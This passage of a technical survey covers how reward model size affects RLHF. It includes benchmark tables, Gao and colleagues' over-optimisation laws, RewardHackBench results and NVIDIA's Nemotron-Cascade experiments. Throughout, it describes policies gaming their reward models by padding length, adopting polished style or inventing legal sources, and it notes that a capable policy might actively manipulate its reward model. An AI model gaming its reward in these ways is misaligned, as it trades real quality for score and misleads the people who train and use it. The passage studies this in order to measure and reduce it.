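| Safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 87.3 | 93.1 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 43.1 | 67.7 | 81.2 |

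At 3B or 4B, the models lose at most 3.6 points on safety and focus. The Llama model's overall drop from 84.1 to 74.7 comes mainly from precise instructions, ties, factuality and mathematics. Below 3B, safety and focus scores fall further. Between 8B and 0.6B, Qwen3's error rate rises from 3.6% to 20.6% on focus and from 6.0% to 15.6% on safety. Safety is still the 0.6B model's best area, with a score of 84.4, but a developer who needs reliable judgements about harmful requests may not accept two and a half times as many errors.

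Accuracy on Ties falls the most in both families, by 38 or 39 points from the largest model to the smallest. The scoring is strict, since one misplaced answer can fail a prompt. But the drop also means that small models give quite different scores to equally correct answers.

How much accuracy on mathematics falls with size depends heavily on the model family. Qwen3 loses only 5.4 points between 8B and 0.6B, while Llama loses 18 between 8B and 1B. The 0.6B Qwen3 model scores higher than the 3B Llama model, which fits Malik and colleagues' observation that Qwen-based reward models are unusually good at mathematics.

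Malik and colleagues also compared 8B and 70B reward models trained on the same combination of the Tulu comparisons and the earlier, much smaller Skywork set.

| Area | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | Llama 3.1 Instruct 70B | Tulu 3 SFT 8B | Tulu 3 SFT 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 81.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 69.9 | 57.9 | 67.8 |
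| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| Focus | 90.7 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| Ties | 76.4 | 88.3 | 60.6 | 83.1 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.1 | 68.2 | 72.2 |

For both starting points, the 70B models did better than the 8B models on factuality, mathematics and ties, slightly worse on precise instructions and safety, and clearly worse on focus. The average gain was only 3.3 or 4.0 points, depending on the starting point, for nearly nine times as many parameters. These figures probably understate the benefit of size, because Malik and colleagues tried many training settings at 8B and only a few at 70B.

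One plausible explanation is that a reward model can detect a factual error only if it has learned the relevant fact, and larger networks store more facts. Detecting an off-topic answer takes less knowledge, so the training comparisons matter more. The Tulu 8B model scored 93.7 on focus when trained on the Skywork comparisons alone and 71.3 when trained on the Tulu comparisons alone, a wider gap than the one between Qwen3's 8B and 0.6B models. For factuality, the Tulu comparisons were better, at 74.3 compared with 62.9.

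The evidence on precise instructions is less clear. The score rises by 20.6 points between Llama's 3B and 8B models, but barely changes among the others and falls slightly from 8B to 70B. This part of the benchmark has only 160 prompts, and most of the reward models in these tables score below 50.

### Style and substance

RM-Bench separates a response's content from its style. Its normal comparisons use two responses written in a similar style, while in its hard comparisons the wrong response has the more polished style.

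| Model | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.7 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The smallest model does only slightly better than chance when style and correctness conflict. From 8B to 0.6B, Qwen3's accuracy falls by 7.7 points on normal comparisons and 15.3 points on hard ones. The smaller models evidently rely more on style.

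Like the bias towards length, this weakness could matter more in RLHF than on a test set, because adding headings or sounding more confident is usually easier for a policy to learn than solving harder problems.

This weakness doesn't depend only on size. The 70B reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which was trained on different comparisons, scored 80.0 on normal test comparisons and 54.0 on hard ones, slightly below the 0.6B Qwen3 model. Good training comparisons can therefore make a small model less dependent on style than a much larger one, but among models trained on the same comparisons, the larger ones in both families did better.

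### Reward models below half a billion parameters

A reward model can be even smaller, especially if it doesn't have to share the policy's architecture. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) used two sizes of ModernBERT, with 150 million and 400 million parameters. ModernBERT is an encoder, a transformer in which attention at each position covers the tokens both before and after it. Policies use decoders, in which attention covers only earlier tokens. Encoders learn by filling in hidden words.

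Pan turned ranking into the same kind of task. The input contains an instruction, two responses and a sentence that identifies the better response by number, but the number is hidden and the model has to fill it in. This worked considerably better than adding an ordinary classification layer.

Pan trained a separate specialist for each of three areas of the original RewardBench, then trained one 400M model on all the data together:

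| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One 400M model for all areas | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400M reasoning specialist slightly outscored a model 175 times its size, and the safety specialist came within 3.5 points of that larger model. Chat was the weakest area, though further training on conversations raised the score to 83.9. The single model scored lower than the specialists in every area, and its 14.5-point loss on reasoning removed most of its appeal. Pan also averaged the specialists' weights, but the resulting model didn't perform well in every area.

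The single model may have failed for reasons other than its size. About 65% of its training comparisons were about chat, which may have kept it from learning the other areas well. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3-0.6B, also a single model for all areas, scored 85.2 on RewardBench after training on roughly 90 times as much data. With enough good comparisons, a network not much larger than Pan's can apparently cover several areas at once.

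Pan's results are also not directly comparable with the 70B model's, because Pan's encoder received both responses together and could compare them line by line, while RewardBench normally has a reward model score each response separately. Pan acknowledges this difference. Judging responses in pairs also limits how a developer could use these models, because PPO and GRPO need a score for every response. The developer could score a GRPO group of eight responses by running all 28 comparisons and counting each response's wins, but that would use up much of the saving from the small model.

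The encoder doesn't share the policy's tokenizer either. These models are better suited to filtering data or choosing between finished answers in a known area, such as code.

### Why a small model can beat an older large one

Liu and colleagues point out that their 1.7B model averages 75.2 on the seven benchmarks, above the 73.8 of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best open reward model before theirs. The comparison is useful for anyone choosing a reward model to download, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant, because the two models were also trained on different data.

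Better data could account for the whole difference. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 2B on their curated comparisons, and it averaged 74.0. Another team's reward model from the same language model averaged about 66. The two teams' training methods weren't identical, but the 8-point gap is as large as the one between Qwen3's 0.6B and 8B models.

Going from 70B to 1.7B halves the size about 5.4 times. If each halving lowers accuracy by between 1 point, as in the experiments by Malik and colleagues, and 2.3 points, as in the Qwen3 family, the total loss is between 5 and 12 points. A gain of about 8 points from better data could cancel that. These numbers come from different tests, so the sum is only a rough check, but it shows that a small model can rank more accurately than a large one even if size matters a lot.

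The obvious test would be to train a 70B model on the same 26 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues expected larger models to do better, but they did not run this test because of the cost of training and using a model that size.

The starting language model also matters. Liu and colleagues used their curated comparisons to train reward models from several other families:

| Pretrained model | Average over seven benchmarks |
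|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.8 |

Among the models with 7B to 9B parameters, the averages range from 75.4 to 85.8, a wider spread than the 8.4 points between Qwen3's smallest and largest models. The 1B Gemma 3 model scored slightly higher than the 7B Qwen2.5 model. A developer who uses only the policy's own family can't choose a higher-scoring reward model from another family. For a Qwen policy, the best small reward model might be a Gemma model, which would have a different tokenizer and no shared lineage.

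Some of the apparent progress may also come from prior exposure to the benchmarks. Many benchmarks reuse problems from well-known tests, and those problems could have appeared in a language model's pretraining data. Liu and colleagues removed any comparison that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter check later found no remaining copies. But they couldn't remove such text from the pretraining data of Qwen3 or Llama, and they used the average score on six of the benchmarks to guide their work.

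The original RewardBench is an especially doubtful measure of progress. Of its top 20 models, 16 had the same base model or very similar training data. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results elsewhere. Good models also score too close together on RewardBench to show much difference. Qwen3's 4B and 8B models are only 0.3 points apart on it, but 2.7 points apart on RewardBench 2. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished questions from real users.

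Liu and colleagues measured how often each model agreed with new human judgements in a private test set. Their 1.7B model agreed 71.0% of the time, the 4B model 75.6% and the Llama-based 8B model 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed 74.3% of the time, more often than the 1.7B model, even though the 1.7B model had scored almost 5 points higher on the seven public benchmarks. The 1.7B model's familiarity with the public benchmarks might explain the reversal, but so might differences in what the tests cover. On PPE Preference, which also uses human choices, GPT-4o and the 1.7B model scored almost the same.

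An overall average can mislead. The 1.7B model has a higher one than INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, and on RewardBench 2 it also scores higher in precise instructions (45.0 to 41.9) and mathematics (72.7 to 69.9). But it scores lower on factuality (65.8 to 74.1), safety (89.1 to 96.4) and ties (48.7 to 86.2). A developer who replaced the 70B model because of the average would get a reward model that misses more false statements and makes about three times as many errors on safety.

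## How reward model size changes over-optimisation

A flaw that barely lowers a reward model's ranking accuracy can still dominate the responses that optimisation selects. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a flaw that pushes their scores above all the others. A random pair contains one flawed and one normal response only about 2% of the time, so the flaw lowers ranking accuracy by at most two percentage points. But best-of-16 sampling would return a flawed response 15% of the time, best-of-100 63% of the time, and best-of-1,000 almost always.

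In an example from Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 1.2B-parameter policy generated N answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with only 12 million parameters picked the best one, and a much larger reward model then scored it.

| Answers sampled | Answer chosen | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
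| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small model chose the right answer from 10 samples, but with 30 or more it always chose a wrong one that it scored higher. Results for a single question are erratic, as the last two rows show, but averages over many questions form smooth curves that rise and then fall.

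### Measuring quality with a gold model

To plot such a curve, researchers need to know the true quality of responses at every stage of optimisation, which takes more judgements than people can supply. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Even by machine, generating and scoring these took about 700 GPU hours.

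Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models trained on its labels as they would on human ones. The researchers then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold score, which is true quality by definition in this experiment, to measure whether the responses improved.

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6B reward model, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy had 1.2 billion in the main experiments. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The label always favoured the response with the higher gold score, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human ones. Because a KL penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, the researchers ran PPO without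 one except when testing the penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of one.

Over-optimisation appeared even though all the models, including the policy and the proxies, used the GPT-3 architecture. The smallest proxy was 1/400 of the policy's size and the largest was 2.5 times its size. The study dates from 2022 and its models are weak by current standards, but it varies reward model size a thousandfold within one architecture.

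### Two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score $R$ then followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which depend on the reward model and its training data.

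The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gold score peaks at distance $d = \alpha/2\beta$, though a figure caption in the paper wrongly gives this value as the maximum score. The gain falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

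For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \text{KL}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Here the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. This formula can't be right for very small $d$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues tried versions without that problem, but those versions either predicted the later part of the curve less well or needed an extra parameter.

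Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N law using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The law then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Suppose a small reward model has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and a large one has $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.16$. These values are illustrative and don't come from the experiments.

| KL divergence (nats) | Approximate N | Gold score, small model | Gold score, large model |
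|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 147 | **0.80** | 1.36 |
| 9.8 | 47,000 | 0.55 | **1.56** |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.44 |

The small model's curve peaks at 0.80, at 4 nats, and the large model's peaks at 1.56, near 9.8 nats. A developer using the small model should therefore stop at about 150 samples, because drawing more would raise the score the small model gives while making the answers worse. With the large model, the answers keep improving well beyond any number of samples a developer would normally draw.

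### How the coefficients changed with size

In the experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, $\alpha$ also changed smoothly with size. The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the parameter count changed a coefficient by about the same amount.

A lower $\beta$ helps even if $\alpha$ stays the same. In the example, where $\alpha$ is 0.8, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.16 would raise the peak from 0.80 to 1.00 and move it from 4 nats to 6.25 nats.

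For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size, so only $\beta$ differed between small and large reward models. At 1 nat, $\log d$ is zero, so the law gives a gold score of $\alpha$ for every size. Beyond that, the gap in gold score between a small and a large model is the difference in their $\beta$ values multiplied by $d\log d$, which keeps growing as $d$ increases.

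Suppose, again for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 1 and that $\beta$ is 0.5 for a small reward model and 0.4 for a large one. At 4 nats, the policy scores 1.31 with the small model and 1.45 with the large one. At 25 nats, it scores 0.98 and 1.78. The score peaks at about 7 nats with the small model and about 20 with the large one. If the law holds, using a small reward model lowers quality a little under light optimisation and much more under heavy optimisation.

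These KL figures don't give a fair comparison between reinforcement learning and best-of-N, because reinforcement learning changes the policy in many ways that don't affect the reward and so needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

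### Why small models have lower peaks

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients with a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. The simplest kind comes from random error. Suppose that a proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among responses with a proxy score of $s$, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

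If the noise has the same variance as the gold score, the proxy ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and a response with a proxy score of 3 has an average gold score of 1.5. If the noise has three times that variance, accuracy falls to 67% and the average gold score to 0.75. A less accurate reward model therefore produces less of the improvement it predicts. But in both cases a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average, so this kind of error, which Gao and colleagues link to $\alpha$, can't make quality decline.

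The decline occurs only if the reward model makes errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to favour length. Favouring length works until the policy writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of $\beta$. If they are right, larger reward models have a lower $\beta$ because they remain reliable on less familiar responses.

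This explains why two reward models with the same accuracy on ordinary responses could behave differently in training. But it is an interpretation of the curves, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it by examining the errors. They also warn that a more capable policy might actively manipulate its reward model, and these laws could then break down.

### How small is too small, and how much data helps

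Gao and colleagues trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but these ranked responses at close to chance and they left them out of their fits. The minimum useful size for a reward model probably depends on the task and on pretraining, and a modern 0.6B model is far above it.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing, and repeating the data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above the 2,000 threshold, more data improved every reward model, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need much less data to cross the threshold, although this contradicted other results within OpenAI and may have been a quirk of the set-up.

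A developer might be able to make up for a small reward model by training it on more comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of how they reached it. If so, a small model trained on enough data would be as robust as a large one trained on less, and the developer could check its robustness from the validation loss, without training a policy. They found only weak evidence for this, based on best-of-1,000 gold scores. Larger models also improve faster with added data, so a small model would need a lot more data to catch up.

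The KL penalty doesn't make up for a weaker reward model either. In these experiments, it kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result might depend on their training settings.

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7B model trained on human preferences. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Larger proxies again led to better final gold scores. With a single proxy and noisy labels, a KL penalty of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but reduced performance considerably. They mainly studied combining several proxies, which reduced over-optimisation at every size they tested.

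### Whether a larger policy exploits a small model faster

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy is more likely to find the errors in a small reward model. They trained policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same 12M reward model, then repeated the test with a 3B reward model.

The 6B policy started with better responses than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. It also reached a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps. The 6B policy was 500 times the size of the 12M reward model, a much larger ratio than most developers would use.

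This result is encouraging for anyone pairing a large policy with a small reward model, and later research has relied on it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, for example, cites it to justify using a policy with only 410 million parameters. But two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and both policies were far less capable than current ones. The result may not always hold, since in the October 2026 experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the largest policy declined earliest with one type of judge.

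The result also doesn't mean that the reward model's size should stay fixed as policies grow. If a larger policy has less to gain, a reward model with a low peak may barely improve it.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, addresses that gap. It asks how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence may not exceed a budget of $K$ nats. The answer is roughly

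$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. Leaving out the constants, the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$.

The formula follows from the fact that the largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is, for large $n$, about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. A budget of $K$ nats lets a policy pick the best of roughly $e^K$ responses, which gives a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But the comparisons must also identify which response is best. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and only a fraction $p$ of those suit the prompt, so they can identify the best of roughly $pM$. The smaller of $e^K$ and $pM$ determines the gain.

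The budget should therefore be about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. Even if $p$ were 1, the budget for 10,000 comparisons should be at most about 9 nats, and a hundred times as many comparisons would add only 4.6 nats.

This formula doesn't include the reward model's size. The proof covers any method of using the comparisons, so in the theory no reward model can exceed the limit, however large, though a small one could fall short of it. But the theory treats the quality of each response as an independent random number, which a reward model can learn only from comparisons. Real reward models also have knowledge from pretraining, and larger ones generally have more, so a large one might exceed the theory's limit for a given number of comparisons.

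The experiments used Qwen3 proxy reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters, each with a scalar head. A 70B reward model based on Llama 3.3 provided the gold scores, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated the responses. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, the researchers ran best-of-N sampling with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score.

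The peak rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. With noise-free labels, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the 0.6B proxy, 0.989 for 1.7B and 0.972 for 4B, where 1 is a perfect fit. A straight line in $M$ had an $R^2$ of only 0.571 for the 0.6B proxy. When about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true ranking, the $R^2$ of the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit was still 0.951 for 0.6B and 0.963 for 1.7B. A method that approximates the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning gave similar results.

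Changing the proxy's size didn't change the form of the law, though the fit was slightly looser for the largest proxy. Statistical tests distinguished $\sqrt{\log M}$ from plain $\log M$ for the two larger proxies, but both formulas fit the 0.6B proxy about equally well.

An $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow a curve, regardless of the curve's height. Curves could fit the results of two reward models almost perfectly even if one model produced twice the gain of the other. These fits therefore show that the 0.6B and 4B reward models both benefit from more data in the same slow way, but not that the 0.6B model is as good as the 4B one.

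That slow growth matters for a developer who hopes to make up for a smaller reward model with more data. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The 2020 summarisation results suggested that a reward model thirteen times smaller would need about 64 times as many comparisons to recover its lost accuracy. An increase of about that size, from 64,000 comparisons to 4 million, would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 17%. More data might therefore restore a small model's accuracy on a test set but add little to what a policy can gain from training against that model.

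### Resistance to particular tricks

The gold-proxy experiments measure the total effect of a reward model's errors but don't identify them. RewardHackBench, introduced in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), tests for specific weaknesses. Each of its 1,203 pairs has a good response and a "hacked" one that looks just as good but contains a deliberate flaw. The 13 kinds of flaw include invented legal sources, missing steps in an argument, confident errors and good answers to the wrong question.

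Most of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good responses, GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each response, and three law students checked the results. The hacked versions were only 1% longer on average, so a bias towards length couldn't explain much. The remaining 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each reward model scored the good response higher. Guessing would get 50%.

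| Reward model | Size | Law, policy and compliance | General instructions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6B | 71 | 63 | 68 |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 74 | 65 | 70 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 | 3B | 66 | 85 | 74 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 | 3B | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 81 | 58 | 71 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 80 | 89 | 84 |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 | 8B | 78 | 64 | 72 |
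| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 83 | 76 | 80 |

Liu, Bo and colleagues conclude that scale alone doesn't solve the problem. The 20B model has a lower average than the better 3B model, and the two 8B models are 12 points apart. But the two smallest models have the two lowest averages, and within the InternLM2 family, going from 1.8B to 20B raised the average by 10 points. Size seems to help, but differences in training data and base models matter at least as much.

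Even within a family, a larger model isn't better at everything. The 20B InternLM2 model was far better than the 1.8B one at resisting flattering arguments (91% against 51%), but worse at rejecting responses padded with unhelpful citations (79% against 96%). Both differences are large, which matters because each kind of flaw has only 46 to 134 test pairs, too few for small differences to mean much.

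The 0.6B model's worst result was on invented sources. It scored the good response higher in only 21 of 62 pairs, so adding a fake court case usually didn't lower the score and often raised it. A policy trained on legal questions with this reward model could learn to invent cases. Neither the reward model's overall average of 68% nor its score of 85.2 on the original RewardBench shows this specific weakness.

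Larger models had serious weaknesses too. When the hacked response dropped appropriate cautions such as "likely" or "in most cases", the 3B GRM model preferred the good response only 21% of the time and the 8B FsfairX model 40%, compared with 71% for the 0.6B model. Developers should therefore test a reward model of any size for the tricks that matter in its intended use.

RewardHackBench doesn't involve training a policy. A reward model may fail on a trick that its policy never learns, or pass all 13 tests and still have a weakness they don't cover. The same paper proposes repairing such weaknesses by editing the scalar head.

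### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

The main objection to the gold-proxy experiments is that the gold model is itself a reward model with errors. In the riddle example, it gave the pothole answer a higher score than "A sponge", so choosing the pothole answer counted as an improvement under the experiment's definition.

These experiments can't detect errors that the gold and proxy models share. If both overrate confident answers, the policy can become increasingly confident while both scores rise. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models throughout and acknowledge that reward models tend to be correlated with one another. The experiments also don't measure the gap between what labellers choose and what they want. With human labels, over-optimisation could therefore start earlier than the curves suggest.

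Shared errors could also distort the comparison between sizes. A 3B proxy is half the size of the 6B gold model and has the same architecture, so it may be able to copy quirks of the gold model that a 3M proxy can't. Part of the advantage of larger proxies might come from this resemblance, and no reward model resembles a person that closely. Using a gold model from another family, as the Qwen3 experiments did, should reduce the problem.

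*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* shows how much the choice of gold model can matter. Its 32B gold model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. This model then scored policies trained with two kinds of judge, one that gave only a verdict and one that reasoned first. In two comparisons, the policies trained with the verdict-only judge scored higher, by margins that imply winning about 60 of 80 direct contests. When a different and much larger model judged 80 pairs of stories from those policies, the ones trained with the verdict-only judge won only 42, which is indistinguishable from chance.

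In one of those comparisons, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line. A gold model that is given only two stories at a time can't detect repetition across prompts, but a person who used the policy for an afternoon would probably notice it.

Over-optimisation also occurs outside the gold-proxy design. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with human judges, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods such as DPO. The gold-proxy design makes the effect of size easier to separate from differences in data, because every proxy learns from the same labels and the same gold model scores every result. Larger proxies have resisted optimisation better in experiments with GPT-3 and Pythia models, with different gold models, and with noisy labels.

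The exact KL divergence at which quality peaks is much less likely to carry over to another policy, dataset or group of labellers. A developer can measure it by having a strong reward model label some of the policy's responses, training the planned small reward model on those labels, and checking where the strong model's scores begin to fall as the policy is optimised against the small one. Errors shared by the two models would hide some of the loss in quality, so it would be sensible to stop optimising before that point and have people compare the responses.

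## What happens to a policy trained by a small reward model

The experiments on over-optimisation mostly used policies that are weak by current standards. A developer also needs to know how much worse a modern policy is when it is trained with a smaller reward model. Three studies from 2024 to 2026 varied the reward model's size and tested the resulting policies. Larger reward models usually produced better policies, but the differences were sometimes small, and the more accurate reward model didn't always produce the better policy.

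### One 7B policy, four reward models

*Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's account of how it trained a series of reasoning models, has the most direct comparison of reward model sizes. The researchers built reward models from the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct using 82,000 preference comparisons, then used each one to train the same 7B reasoning policy with GRPO.

The main test was ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests on which another language model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. Language models used as judges tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, so ArenaHard also has a style-controlled score, which separates the effect of style from that of content. The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the highest style-controlled score.

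The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored much better when the evaluation did not control for style. The training curves show that this policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B reward model. Smaller reward models had relied more on style in ranking tests, and the policy learned to exploit this reliance.

The choice of reward model also affected skills that the training didn't target. On AIME25, a competition mathematics exam, the policy trained with the 72B model was about 3% more accurate than the one trained with the 7B model. On code, the differences were within 1%, which is too small to mean much because, as the researchers note, RLHF itself adds random variation. NVIDIA had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts, because a program can check those answers more reliably than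 a reward model can. The improvement in mathematics must therefore have been indirect. The researchers think that RLHF helps reasoning by making the policy less repetitive and verbose.

These differences were barely visible in the reward models' RewardBench scores, which were 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 in order of size. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a reward model with a low score usually produced a poor policy, but that above about 90, how easily the reward model was misled by features such as length mattered more than another point of accuracy. The larger reward models were also more reliable on responses unlike those in their training data. Gao and colleagues had suspected that this reliability explains why over-optimisation is milder with larger reward models.

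The small reward model in this study has 7B parameters, the same as the policy, so the experiment shows what a policy loses when its reward model is its own size instead of ten times larger. A 0.6B reward model would be less than a tenth of the smallest size tested, and the policy would probably lose more.

The 72B model may also need less compute than its size suggests. NVIDIA's recipe has no critic or reference model, so a 7B policy needs about 56 GFLOPs per token for generation and training. If the reward model read every token, switching from a 7B to a 72B reward model would raise the total from 70 to 200 GFLOPs. But NVIDIA gives the reward model only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. If the answer makes up a tenth of the response, the switch raises the total by only about 23%. A developer training a reasoning policy therefore has less reason to use a small reward model.

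### Keeping training stable with the 7B reward model

In early runs with the 7B reward model, training collapsed after a few hundred steps. NVIDIA's researchers used three techniques to delay this:

- A KL penalty of strength 0.001.
- Averaging the loss over each response before averaging over the batch. When the loss is an average over all tokens, a response of 4,000 tokens counts four times as much as one of 1,000. Giving each response equal weight slowed the growth in length.
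- Reward shaping, which limits the influence of extreme scores. The software standardises the scores for each prompt, as GRPO does, and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. A score one standard deviation above the average becomes 0.76, and a score three standard deviations above it becomes 0.995.

The table shows the best checkpoint from each run with the 7B reward model before it collapsed.

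| Techniques | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty, averaging by response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| KL penalty, averaging by response, reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

All three runs used the KL penalty, so the increase from 350 to 950 steps came from the other two techniques, and the table can't show how much the penalty helped.

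Adding reward shaping allowed another 400 steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and the AIME25 score by 2.0. The policy may have been learning style for part of that extra training. These are small differences between single checkpoints, but they suggest that a longer stable run with a small reward model isn't proof of a better policy.

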